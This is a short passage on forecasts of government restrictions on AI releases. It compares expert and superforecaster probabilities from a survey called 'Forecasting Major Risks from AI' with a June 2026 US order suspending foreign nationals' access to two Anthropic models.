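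Forecasts of smaller events can be checked sooner. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions, also gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order was an export control and did not stop a first release, so it may not count, but it shows how quickly governments can come close to a step that experts thought would probably take years.
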